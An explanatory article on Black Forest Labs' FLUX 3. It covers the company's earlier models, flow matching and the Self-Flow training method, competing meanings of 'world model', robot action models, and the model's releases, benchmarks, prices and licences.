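# Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 and the move from image generators to world models

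## Black Forest Labs before FLUX 3, and what a world model is

Black Forest Labs, a German artificial intelligence company with offices in Freiburg and San Francisco, develops FLUX, a family of models that generate and edit images. In July 2026 it opened early access to FLUX 3, a single network that learns from images, video and audio together. The company wrote in its announcement, *FLUX 3 - Real World Models*, that such a network "must learn a representation of the world". Whether a video generator counts as a world model depends on the definition. Broadly, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes over time, ideally in response to actions. Researchers and companies apply the term to at least three different things.

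### From latent diffusion to FLUX.2

Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and Andreas Blattmann founded Black Forest Labs in 2024. According to *From the Forest to the Stratosphere*, a profile by Germany's trade agency GTAI, they had developed latent diffusion with Professor Björn Ommer at LMU Munich. That method became the basis of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, which takes many passes through a large network. Doing this on raw pixels required a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest models took 150 to 1,000 days of graphics-processor time, much of it spent on detail that viewers barely perceive. To reduce this, they first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller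 grid of numbers and can restore it. The diffusion model then works only on the compressed version, called the latent, and the autoencoder turns its output back into pixels. FLUX models keep this two-part design.

Rombach took part of the team to the British company Stability AI. The group left in spring 2024, as The Decoder reported in *Former Stable Diffusion developers launch Flux, a new image model challenging Midjourney*. On 1 August, Black Forest Labs (2024) announced its launch, a $31 million seed round led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and FLUX.1, a set of text-to-image models. In the same post, the company promised a text-to-video system as its next product. Its next releases were all image models, and outside users didn't get video until FLUX 3, two years later.

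The company released FLUX1.1 [pro], another text-to-image model, and FLUX.1 Fill, which repaints part of an existing picture. FLUX.1 Kontext followed in May 2025. It accepts an image as well as text, so one model can both generate and edit. In *FLUX.1 Kontext*, Batifol, Diagne and colleagues (2025) append the compressed reference image to the sequence that the network is generating, and continue training with the same objective as before. Each piece of the sequence has a position code with coordinates for time, height and width. The time coordinate is zero for single images, and Kontext uses it to distinguish reference images from the output. So the architecture had room for a time axis well before the company released a video model. The launch post, Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX.1 Kontext and the BFL Playground* (2025), listed limited world knowledge among the model's failures and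 showed an image that had visibly degraded after six successive edits.

FLUX.2 followed in November 2025. It combines up to ten reference images and edits at up to four megapixels. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) describes pairing a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model from the French company Mistral, which supplies knowledge about the world, with an image generator that handles space, materials and composition. FLUX.2 [klein], a small and fast version, came out in January 2026. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* reports a speed of under half a second per image on modern hardware, and the smaller variant runs on a consumer graphics card.

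| Model | Launch | Parameters | Access at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | 12 billion | Paid API |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | August 2024 | 12 billion | Open weights, non-commercial |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | August 2024 | 12 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] and [max] | May 2025 | undisclosed | Paid API |
| FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | May 2025 | 12 billion | Private beta |
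| FLUX.2 [pro] and [flex] | November 2025 | undisclosed | Paid API |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | Open weights, separate licence for commercial use |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | Open weights, non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | Open weights, Apache 2.0 |

The access column reflects the company's business model, which it calls "open core". Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, though the licence may forbid commercial use. The Apache 2.0 licence permits it. Black Forest Labs sells its strongest models through an API, a paid connection to its servers, and sells commercial licences for some of its open weights. The University of Florida's guide to *FLUX.2 [klein]* lists prices from $0.014 per image. When Andreessen Horowitz invested in the company, Midha, Mascorro and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Investing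 in Black Forest Labs* that they expected it to release its core models "with permissive licenses". The company has instead given the fully permissive licence to its fastest and smallest models.

Investors have backed the arrangement heavily. In December 2025 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, including the new money. Black Forest Labs' *Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025) names Salesforce Ventures and Anjney Midha's firm AMP as co-leads; Midha had been one of the Andreessen Horowitz partners behind the seed round. Sifted's *German AI startup Black Forest Labs raises $300m Series B* (2025) puts the company's total fundraising at more than $450 million in just over a year. In the funding post, the company was already looking beyond image generation to models that would unify "visual perception, generation, memory, and reasoning".

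Open weights let outsiders run and adapt a model, but they reveal little about how it was made. For FLUX.2 [dev], the European Open Source AI Index found no training code and no list of data sources. The missing list matters more once a company makes claims about physical understanding, because without it outsiders can't check whether a scene the model renders correctly closely resembles one in its training set.

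### Flow matching

All FLUX models learn by flow matching, a way to train a generator by teaching a network the direction that leads from random noise to real data. Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, the Black Forest Labs paper that introduced the training method behind FLUX 3, give the standard version as follows. Take a piece of clean data, x₀, cut into tokens: small pieces such as image patches or stretches of video or audio. Take random noise of the same size, x₁. A number t between 0 and 1 sets the mixture of the two:

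xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

The mixture xₜ is pure data at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. In between, it moves along a straight line at the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network receives only xₜ and t, and training adjusts it to minimize the squared difference between its output and x₁ − x₀.

For example, if the data is a single number, 2, and the noise is −1, the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. At t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Generation starts from the noise at t = 1 and moves back to t = 0, subtracting the velocity times the step size at each step. One full step gives −1 − (−3) = 2, the data value. Four steps of 0.25 pass through −0.25, 0.5 and 1.25 and also reach 2.

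With only one data point, one step is enough. A real training set has many, and lines from different data points pass through the same noisy mixture, so the output with the lowest penalty is the average of their velocities. Suppose the data contain the values 2 and 4 equally often. Starting from noise of −1, the average velocity is −1 − 3 = −4, and a single step lands on 3, which is not in the data. In an image, this averaging produces a blur. Smaller steps avoid this because the estimate improves as the mixture becomes less noisy. The path from −1 then bends and ends at 2.

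Each pass through the network is a denoising step, and Batifol and colleagues give 50 to 250 passes as typical for one sample. Developers cut the number by distillation, in which they train a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps; FLUX.2 [klein] needs four. The straight line helps too. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, written while the group was still at Stability AI, point out that curved paths need many steps to follow, whereas a straight one could in principle take a single step. They then compared 61 training formulations on two image datasets. Plain straight-line training ranked behind an older diffusion recipe. It came out on top only after they made the network practise more often at intermediate noise levels, where the prediction is hardest. (Readers who go to the wider literature will meet the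 opposite convention: *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) puts noise at t = 0 and data at t = 1, which reverses the sign of the velocity.)

In the formula, x₀ can stand for video frames, sound or a list of motor commands for a robot as well as an image, which makes it plausible to extend one model across all of them. But the formula has no term relating an action to its consequences. The objective favours samples that resemble the training data, so a model has to learn cause and effect as a by-product, or from actions added to the data.

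### Three things called a world model

The older technical meaning of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress each frame of a video game into a short code, and a second to predict the next code from the current one and the player's action. A third, very small network then learned to play the game. In one experiment, it trained entirely inside the predicted game before they moved it to the real one.

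The player's action is one of the inputs there, but much recent usage of "world model" no longer requires actions as an input. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) finds no accepted definition and notes that the term now covers video systems with no explicit notion of action or reward. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model must capture how the environment evolves under actions, in a form useful for control, and generating plausible future video is not enough.

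In current announcements the term can refer to a simulator, to something inside a video predictor, or to a robot controller.

One kind of world model is a simulator that responds to actions. It receives the current scene and an action, such as a key press or the movement of a robot arm, returns the next scene, and repeats the cycle. A clip made from a text prompt does not qualify, however realistic it looks, because nobody can intervene while it unfolds. The natural test is to try different actions from the same starting scene and compare the results with what really happens. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) holds such models to a high standard, comparing them with conventional simulation software on capabilities that include physics, controllability and feedback about the state of the scene.

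A controller that trains inside a learned simulator can earn a high score by exploiting even small errors that the real environment does not share. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such a controller as optimising "against the quirks of a neural network". In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) reduced the problem by making the simulated game noisier and less certain, which made the errors harder to exploit.

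**An internal representation.** A network that predicts video well may learn facts about the scene that no single frame shows, such as that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a box. This sense of "world model" is the closest to how Black Forest Labs describes FLUX 3. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that internet video is the only source of physical experience that currently scales, and that it implicitly contains information about the persistence of objects, the difference between rigid and soft bodies, and the order of causes and effects. A model that compresses such video well should therefore have to capture some of that structure.

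Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of generative training, argues that reconstructing pixels wastes a network's capacity on light and texture, and that a model should predict in an abstract space instead. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* concedes that exact pixels are not the goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to see what a representation has lost. It also warns that appearance is a poor guide, because a model can track the state of a scene well but render it badly, or produce striking video but be unreliable for control.

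Better evidence comes from using the network's internal features for another task, such as steering a robot after little extra training. Even then, a good result might come from general visual skill rather than knowledge of how things move. Comparing the network with an equally large model trained only on still images would help separate the two explanations.

**A policy that predicts futures and actions together.** A policy is the part of a robot system that chooses what to do. Some policies now output a short prediction of what the camera will see, along with the commands that should make it happen. These models propose the action themselves, whereas a simulator has to accept any action the user supplies, including a bad one. *From Generation to Simulation* leaves policies out of its main comparison for a related reason: they return commands or scores, while a simulator returns the state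 of the world. Researchers usually measure a policy by how often the robot completes its task. A high success rate is good evidence about the tasks tested, but it doesn't show that the model would correctly predict the result of a bad command.

In 2026, the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li proposed a similar division into renderers that generate pixels, simulators that predict how states change, and planners that propose actions. An ordinary text-to-video model is a renderer in her scheme. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that her categories sort models by output, when one internal model could in principle produce all three kinds. Black Forest Labs is betting with FLUX 3 that one model can do this, a claim that needs separate evidence for each kind of output.

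### Two kinds of robot policy

The robot results of 2026 mostly compare two designs. One is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which starts from a network already trained on images and text. Developers fine-tune it (train it further) on recorded robot demonstrations until it maps a camera image and an instruction to motor commands. *LaLa-World* (2026) lists Physical Intelligence's π0.5 among the VLAs and stresses that such models predict only actions. A person about to move a cup, by contrast, can also imagine its path and where it will end up.

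A world action model (WAM) adds that prediction. In the notation of *EVO-WAM* (2026), it samples a video V and a set of actions A together from p(V, A | h, ℓ), where h is what the robot currently sees and senses and ℓ is the instruction. A VLA produces only A. Both usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, all at once. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the WAM DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, builds on a pretrained video generator, and was trained by flow matching to predict video and actions jointly.

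The main argument for WAMs is that they have more data to learn physics from. A VLA inherits language and the meaning of objects from its image-and-text training, but it learns physics only from the robot's own actions, and robot recordings are scarce. A WAM starts from a generator already trained on large amounts of video. *EVO-WAM* adds a second possible advantage. Since a WAM produces matching video and actions, it might generate some of its own training material. It would then risk learning from a model's mistakes, a problem Ha and Schmidhuber ran into.

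World action models (WAMs) also have drawbacks. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) notes that one network must generate both detailed pictures and precise commands, and that these two objectives may conflict. Much of the picture is also irrelevant to the task. *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026) points out that WAMs which predict ordinary video still have to predict background, texture and lighting. Its own model predicts changes in depth and in more abstract image features instead.

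Nor do all WAMs generate video while the robot is working. *From World Models to World Action Models* distinguishes four designs:

- The model generates a future video first, and a second module works out which actions would produce it.
- The action module reads the internal features of a video predictor.
- One network generates video and actions jointly.
- The policy predicts future video only during training, as an additional exercise.

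*EVO-WAM*'s formula describes the joint design, but the tutorial uses the name more loosely for all four designs. The choice of design affects speed, because a robot that has to wait for dozens of denoising steps on a full video reacts late. It also affects what a test result can show, because a WAM and a VLA such as π0.5 typically differ both in the data used to train their starting network and in what they learn to predict afterwards. If the WAM wins, that result alone doesn't show which difference was responsible.

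## What was announced in July 2026 and what has been released since

Black Forest Labs opened early access to FLUX 3 on 23 July 2026 and set out plans for four products built on it. In the announcement, the company described its goal, "visual intelligence", as models that "perceive, predict, and act across physical and digital environments".

Robin Rombach, the company's chief executive, said in a launch statement quoted by VentureBeat, "A model that only learns images can only generate images." The company argues that images, video and audio are partial records of the same events. A photograph shows how a scene is arranged at one moment, video adds movement, and sound can reveal an impact that the camera missed. A network that learns from all three has to make them consistent, so the sound of a crash has to come when the objects collide. The company concludes that such a network will learn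 about the events themselves.

Google had made much the same argument in June for Gemini Omni, its own video and audio model, which it said had an intuitive grasp of gravity and fluid dynamics. VentureBeat concluded that talk of world models no longer distinguishes vendors, since neither company had published a benchmark that measures physical understanding.

### What the July version could do

FLUX 3 could generate clips of up to 20 seconds, with sound, in a single run. VentureBeat counted that among the longest yet achieved, level with OpenAI's discontinued Sora. A user could start from several kinds of input:

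- a text prompt
- an image, as the opening frame or as a visual reference
- a reference clip, from which the model carries a character or another element into a new scene
- existing video and audio, which the model continues
- keyframes (fixed moments in the clip), between which the model fills in the motion

Software agents could also chain clips into sequences of several minutes, using reference images to keep the characters consistent.

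In all of these modes the user sets the conditions in advance, so none of them makes FLUX 3 a simulator that responds to actions. With keyframes, the user chooses the result and the model generates a path to it, which is the reverse of a simulator's task. Continuation is the closest to prediction because the model has to extend footage it did not make, but the user can still describe what should happen next.

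In July, anyone could apply for early access to the video model, but Black Forest Labs had to approve each applicant, and there was no public API. According to VentureBeat, the early testers were the design platform Canva, the German publisher Burda, and the creative-software companies Magnific, Krea and Picsart. For robot control, Black Forest Labs planned to work through selected partners, beginning with the Swiss company mimic robotics.

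### The preference tests

The main evidence for video quality was a set of tests in which raters compared ten-second clips from FLUX 3 with clips from a rival model, all generated from text at 720p with audio. The second column below gives the share of comparisons that FLUX 3 won, according to Black Forest Labs. The third is a calculation of how many comparisons a test would need to distinguish that share from an even split.

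| Rival model | Preferred FLUX 3 | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 52% | about 2,400 |
| Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | 52% | about 2,400 |
| Happy Horse 1.1 (Alibaba) | 57% | about 200 |
| Happy Horse v1 (Alibaba) | 59% | about 120 |
| Kling v3 Pro (Kuaishou) | 60% | about 100 |
| Grok Imagine Video (xAI) | up to 69% | about 30 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 77% | under 20 |
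| Luma Ray 3.2 | 93% | under 20 |

The calculation starts from the assumption that raters have no real preference, so that each comparison is a coin flip. Over n flips, the share of wins varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and about 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations. A result of 52% lies outside that range only if

1.96 × 0.5/√n < 0.02

which gives n > 2,401. With 100 comparisons the range runs from about 40% to 60%, so a score of 52% would mean nothing. With 1,000 it still runs from about 47% to 53%.

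Even 2,400 comparisons is a minimum. If raters truly prefer FLUX 3 in 52% of cases, a test of that size would detect the preference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would take about 4,900 comparisons. The formula also treats every vote as independent, but ten votes on the same pair of clips carry less information than ten votes on ten different pairs.

Black Forest Labs did not publish the number of comparisons, so the two 52% results could reflect a small lead, a tie or a small deficit. The wins over Runway and Luma would hold up even in a tiny test, but VentureBeat called these the softest comparisons on the list because neither rival was leading the independent video rankings at the time. The phrase "up to" before the Grok figure suggests that there was more than one test and that 69% was the best result. VentureBeat noted that the company also had not provided the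 number of raters, the method, any image benchmarks, prices, service guarantees or downloadable weights.

The company also labeled its chart "preliminary evaluation of an early FLUX 3 candidate". The raters had therefore judged an older version than the one early users received, and the newer version could have been better or worse.

The near-tie with Google mattered more commercially than the one with ByteDance because Gemini Omni Flash was already on sale, while most Western companies could not buy Seedance 2.0. ByteDance had postponed the model's international launch indefinitely after Netflix, Disney and other studios threatened legal action over copyright.

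These tests provide little evidence about whether FLUX 3 models the physical world. A rater may prefer a clip for its faces, sound or lighting even if a glass falls too slowly. As VentureBeat noted, a preference score measures physical accuracy only indirectly. Research benchmarks such as Physics-IQ do test for it, although VentureBeat wrote that no standard test exists.

### From plan to release

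By early December 2026, three of the four planned products were available in some form.

| Product | July plan | Released by early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX 3 Video | Generation and editing, through the API and private access to weights | Generation through the API, 4 August |
| FLUX 3 Action | Selected research and commercial partners | Downloadable weights, September |
| FLUX 3 Image | Generation and editing, through the API and private access to weights | FLUX 3 Image, around 1 October; Image Klein, 15 October; FLUX 3.1 Image, 3 December |
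| FLUX 3 Dev | Open-weight backbone for video, audio, images and actions | No release |

The video model became generally available twelve days after early access opened. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026) presents the release as an initial version. The model generates 20-second clips at 720p, and a separate upscaling step brings them to 1080p. It accepts text prompts, opening images, end frames and keyframes, and can continue up to four seconds of existing video and audio. A draft mode returns a quick, cheap preview, which the model can then render at full quality with the same composition and motion. Before the release, the company had the trust-and-safety firm Cinder test the model for risks including sexual images of children and of people who had not consented.

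The first version, released in August, had fewer features than the company had announced in July. The company postponed generation from reference clips and from combinations of image, video and audio references. It had also promised editing, but the August release covered generation only. Editing could have filled a gap in the company's home market, because Google did not let customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom edit their own uploaded footage with Omni Flash, according to VentureBeat.

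This time the company tested the version it was releasing. It reported the results as Elo ratings, which combine many pairwise votes into one score per model. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means raters are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. FLUX 3 ranked first in text-to-video with 1,135 points. For clips that start from an image, it tied with Seedance 2.0 and beat the other models. These were again internal tests, so an independent ranking could differ.

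**Action.** In July, Black Forest Labs planned to restrict the robot model to partners, but in September it published the weights, along with code and a report on the training. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) describes a world action model with 7 billion parameters, derived from the FLUX 3 backbone. The model led a public ranking for simulated robot tasks at its release and had slipped to second place by 23 October.

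Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Image about ten weeks after the announcement, with the slogan "Control every pixel" on its product page, *FLUX 3 Image*. gen-ai.news' *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026) highlights its local editing, which lets a user make a series of changes to chosen parts of a picture without altering the rest. This has long been a weakness of image generators, because a small change to the prompt can alter the whole picture. Users can also draw boxes to place objects, combine up to ten reference images and generate at up to 4K resolution.

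Two weeks later, Black Forest Labs released a smaller version with downloadable weights. The company's *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) lists the model at 5.6 billion parameters, not counting the text encoder, which processes the prompt. In one compressed format, the model runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The release includes a base model, which developers can fine-tune, and a distilled one. NVIDIA timed the distilled model using 16 denoising steps and the base model using 50. On an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer card, the distilled model takes about four seconds per image.

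In the company's internal tests of text-to-image generation, Image Klein scored 91 Elo points higher than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, the larger of the two small models from January. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means raters would prefer the newer model in about 63% of comparisons, even though it has 38% fewer parameters. Image Klein also ranked first, but the only closed models tested were Ideogram V4.5 and the company's own FLUX.2 [pro].

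According to the post, part of this quality comes from FLUX 3's shared training, since video adds information about motion and audio adds information about events. This is plausible, but comparing FLUX 3 with FLUX.2 can't establish it, because the two generations differ in more than their exposure to video. Establishing it would again require a comparison with a model of the same size trained only on still images.

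FLUX 3.1 Image followed on 3 December. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) calls it the fastest frontier image model in the world. The model takes about three seconds to generate a one-megapixel image. Users can now paint a mask over the area they want to change, and the model changes nothing outside the mask.

For FLUX 3.1 Image, the company cites outside ratings from Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models. It reports that the model scores above Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and ranks 14 places higher than FLUX 3 Image. If so, FLUX 3 Image ranked about fifteenth at best two months after its release.

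### The missing backbone

Black Forest Labs had not released FLUX 3 Dev by early December. It was the last item in the July plan, and VentureBeat reported that the company expected open-weight versions later in the year, without giving their size, hardware requirements or licence.

The absence of FLUX 3 Dev matters more than that of another image model would, because it was to give outsiders a single network for video, sound, images and robot actions, which the company claims to have built. Earlier Dev models covered only images. With FLUX 3 Dev, researchers could examine whether the features that help FLUX 3 generate a falling cup also help a robot catch one, and what happens when they remove one kind of data or add another.

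Outsiders instead have two separate models. Image Klein makes still pictures. FLUX 3 Action predicts both video and robot commands, so it gives researchers part of FLUX 3's video capability, but its developers have already adapted it to robots. Researchers can't use either model to confirm that one set of weights does everything. For now, the evidence for that claim is mainly the company's own account and products whose inner workings customers can't see.

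### Prices and licences

The company had not announced a price for video at the July launch. In August it said only that its draft mode cost "a fraction" of what a full generation does. For comparison, VentureBeat gave $1 as the price of a ten-second 720p clip from Gemini Omni Flash. Google's Veo 3.1 models ranged from $0.50 for the Lite version to $4 for the full one.

Images cost far less. Through the company's API, Image Klein starts at $0.009 per image. FLUX 3.1 Image costs $0.015 in fast mode and $0.030 in quality mode for a one-megapixel image, including any input images. Black Forest Labs confirms in a June 2026 help page, *Can I use the API for a commercial application?*, that customers may use images from the API commercially at no extra charge.

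Companies that run the models on their own computers face different rules. Image Klein comes under the FLUX Kommunity License, which the release post doesn't explain. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a report on the robot model, describes the same licence as non-commercial. This is weak evidence, because AI agents write the French site's articles and publish them before any human reviews them. If the description is right, the terms are stricter than in January, when the smallest FLUX.2 [klein] model came under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

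Black Forest Labs charges for commercial use of its older open-weight models. Its *Overview & Pricing*, last updated in September 2025, sets a fee of $999 a month for up to 100,000 images and one cent for each further image. A business that generates 300,000 images a month would pay $2,999, plus the cost of its own hardware. The company's *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require customers to report data such as the number of images they generate, or to run software that does so. When a licence ends, the customer has to delete the model and any derivatives, including versions fine-tuned on the customer's own data.

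At these rates, running a model in-house saves no money at small volumes. The same 100,000 images would cost about $900 through the Image Klein API, with no hardware to buy. The old fee may not carry over to FLUX 3, but the comparison suggests that licensees pay mainly for control, which lets them keep their data in-house, adapt the model and avoid the delay of a remote server. Avoiding that delay could be decisive for a robot that has to react within a fraction of a second.

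### Extension or change of direction

Black Forest Labs published a second post, *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026), on 23 July about its work with mimic robotics. In it, the company rejected the idea that it was changing course and called physical AI, its term for AI that controls machines, "a natural extension of our roadmap". It argues that robot commands, like video and sound, are a partial record of physical events. The company reports that teaching FLUX 3 to predict actions lowered its video quality only briefly, and concludes that one network can both generate video and predict actions.

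Press coverage largely matched this description. VentureBeat described the company as "expanding its FLUX family beyond image generation". The record supports the company's description in the case of video, which it had promised at its launch and was simply late with.

Robots are a newer interest for the company. Its funding post of December 2025 did not include action among its aims. Robot control first became prominent in March 2026, when the company tested Self-Flow, the training method behind FLUX 3, partly on simulated robot tasks. This is reasonably described as an extension of the technology, but whether it also extends the business depends on who pays for it.

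Most of Black Forest Labs' known customers use its models for images. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) names Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that build on FLUX. It also cites a June case study in which Black Forest Labs counted more than 51 million FLUX images on the creative platform Envato, about a quarter of the images generated there. The market-research firm Sacra describes the company as infrastructure inside Adobe's products rather than a rival to Adobe, which offers a FLUX model in Photoshop. The five early testers of FLUX 3 that VentureBeat named were also media and design companies.

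Three of the five releases since July are image models, and those three are the most recent. The company markets FLUX 3.1 Image to online shops that need whole product catalogues, to studios that need storyboards and to apps that generate images in bulk. It also offers to license the weights and to send engineers to help customers adapt them.

Video prediction accounts for more than 95% of the compute used to train FLUX 3, according to the company's post on mimic, yet most of what the company has released since the July announcement makes still images. This could be sound business if video training improves the image models, as the company maintains, or if video and robots bring in revenue later.

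Image generation alone may not bring in enough at these prices, which helps explain why a company with a successful image business would look for other markets. At $0.015 each, 51 million images would earn $765,000, a small sum for a company that investors valued at $3.25 billion. Envato's actual price may differ, and larger customers surely generate more.

The number of releases is also an imperfect guide to income. A single contract with a carmaker could be worth more than tens of millions of images, and a robot model takes longer to turn into a product than an image model. So far the company can cite one industrial case, at Audi, which has been testing and deploying robots that run on a FLUX 3 model.

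## How FLUX 3 is trained

Black Forest Labs trains FLUX 3 with Self-Flow, a version of flow matching in which the network also learns to predict its own internal features from a noisier input. Chefer and colleagues developed the method on small models, mostly with about 625 million parameters, and described those experiments in detail. The company has given few figures for FLUX 3 itself, so most of what outsiders know about its training comes from these smaller tests.

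### The trouble with borrowed features

In plain flow matching, every token of a training example gets the same amount of noise, and the network can often remove it by using the neighbouring tokens. For example, it can usually repair a noisy patch of fur on a dog's ear by continuing the colour and texture of the patches around it, without recognising that the picture shows a dog. Chefer and colleagues argue that the task therefore does little to make a network learn semantic features, the internal signals that track objects and how they relate.

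In 2024, Yu and colleagues introduced a remedy called REPA, short for representation alignment. It adds a second training goal, which is to match the generator's internal features to those of an encoder, a separate network already trained to describe images. The usual encoder is DINOv2-B, which has just 86 million parameters and can't generate anything, but has learned to group images by meaning. Generators trained with REPA learn faster and produce better images.

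A stronger encoder can make the generated images worse. Chefer and colleagues tried four encoders from the DINO family, and the weakest, DINOv2-B, led to the best images, while the most capable, DINOv3-H+, led to the worst. They suspect a bottleneck, in which the generator comes to depend on fixed features that may not suit its task.

The approach works even less well outside images. For video, the team tried V-JEPA 2, an encoder trained on video, and Depth Anything 3, which estimates distances. Both gave worse results than plain flow matching. DINOv2 improved the score for whole clips but worsened it for individual frames. For audio, the team used the music encoder MERT and concluded that alignment harms generation. That overstates the results, since one of the three measures was practically unchanged (148.88 against 148.87, where lower is better) and the other two improved slightly. Still,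 a company that wants one network for images, video and sound would need a suitable encoder for each, and the paper shows that it is hard to predict which ones will work.

### One training step

Self-Flow replaces the outside encoder with a copy of the generator itself. As in the earlier formula, x₀ is clean data, x₁ is noise, and the noise level runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). A training step then goes like this:

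1. Draw two noise levels, t and s, independently from the same distribution.
2. Pick a random subset of the tokens, which the paper calls a mask. Each token has a fixed chance of at most one half of being in it. The team used 25% for images, 50% for audio and 10% for video, where neighbouring frames repeat so much of each other.
3. Add noise at level s to the tokens in the subset and at level t to the rest. The network in training, called the student, receives this mixture.
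4. Give a second copy of the network, the teacher, the same data and the same noise, but with every token at the lower of the two levels.
5. Train the student to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ for every token, as in plain flow matching. Also train it to predict the teacher's features.
6. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

The teacher isn't trained directly. At every step, each of its weights moves 0.01% of the way toward the student's, so the teacher amounts to an average of the student over roughly the last 10,000 steps. The student uses features from about 30% of the way through its layers to predict the teacher's features from about 70% of the way through, which the teacher computes from a cleaner input.

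Training minimises the sum of two terms:

L = L_gen + γ · L_rep

L_gen is the squared error of the velocity. L_rep is the negative cosine similarity between the student's prediction and the teacher's features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. L_rep is multiplied by a weight γ of 0.8. If L_gen is 1.5 and the cosine similarity is 0.9, the total loss is 1.5 − 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.78.

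Suppose an image has five tokens, each a single number, and brightens steadily from 1 to 5. The draw gives t = 0.8 and s = 0.3, and the mask contains tokens 2 and 4.

| Token | Clean value | Noise | Student's noise level | Student receives | Teacher receives | Velocity to predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −1 |
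| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.1 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.1 | −3 |

The teacher's values rise from each token to the next, so the brightening is easy to see. In the student's version, token 3 drops below token 2 and the pattern is mostly gone. But tokens 2 and 4 are still fairly clean, and the student can use them to work out what tokens 1, 3 and 5 should look like. In a real image, the student might similarly infer a noisy ear from a clearer muzzle on the other side of the picture.

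Generation works as before. All tokens start as pure noise and lose it at the same rate, and the teacher network is no longer needed.

### Why two noise levels and no more

Simpler methods can also make tokens unequal. One replaces some of them with pure noise, which hides them completely. Another, called diffusion forcing, draws a separate noise level for every token. Chefer and colleagues found that both produced much worse images than plain flow matching.

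They blame a mismatch between training and use. During generation, all tokens share one noise level, which falls from high to low, and a network rarely trained on such inputs handles them badly. If noise levels are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1, a single shared level exceeds 0.8 in one of five training examples. If each token has an independent level, all of them exceed 0.8 in one of 25 examples for two tokens, one of 3,125 for five, and effectively never for the 256 tokens of a small image. Full masking causes a similar problem at low noise levels, because some tokens are always pure noise and the network never trains on the nearly clean images that come late in generation.

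The team also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. They measured the results by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network has processed both. A lower FID is better. Removing the feature-prediction goal raised FID by more than 4 points. Removing the unequal noise but keeping the teacher raised it by more than 1 point. Keeping s within 0.2 of t raised FID nearly as much as removing the unequal noise altogether.

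Most of the gain therefore comes from having a network predict its own features, which an earlier method, SRA, did with an averaged teacher. The use of two noise levels is new and adds a smaller but clear improvement.

### Results for one medium at a time

For class-labelled images, the team trained a 675-million-parameter model on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million pictures. For the other tests, it trained models of about 625 million parameters on 20 million captioned images, 6 million videos or 1 million ten-second music clips. FVD and FAD are the video and audio counterparts of FID.

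| Task and measure (lower is better) | Plain flow matching | Best outside encoder | SRA | Self-Flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, FID | 8.30 | 5.89 | 7.27 | 5.70 |
| Text to image, FID | 4.08 | 3.92 | 3.70 | 3.61 |
| Text to video, FVD | 50.95 | 49.59 | 49.75 | 47.81 |
| Text to audio, FAD | 148.87 | 148.88 | 147.22 | 145.65 |

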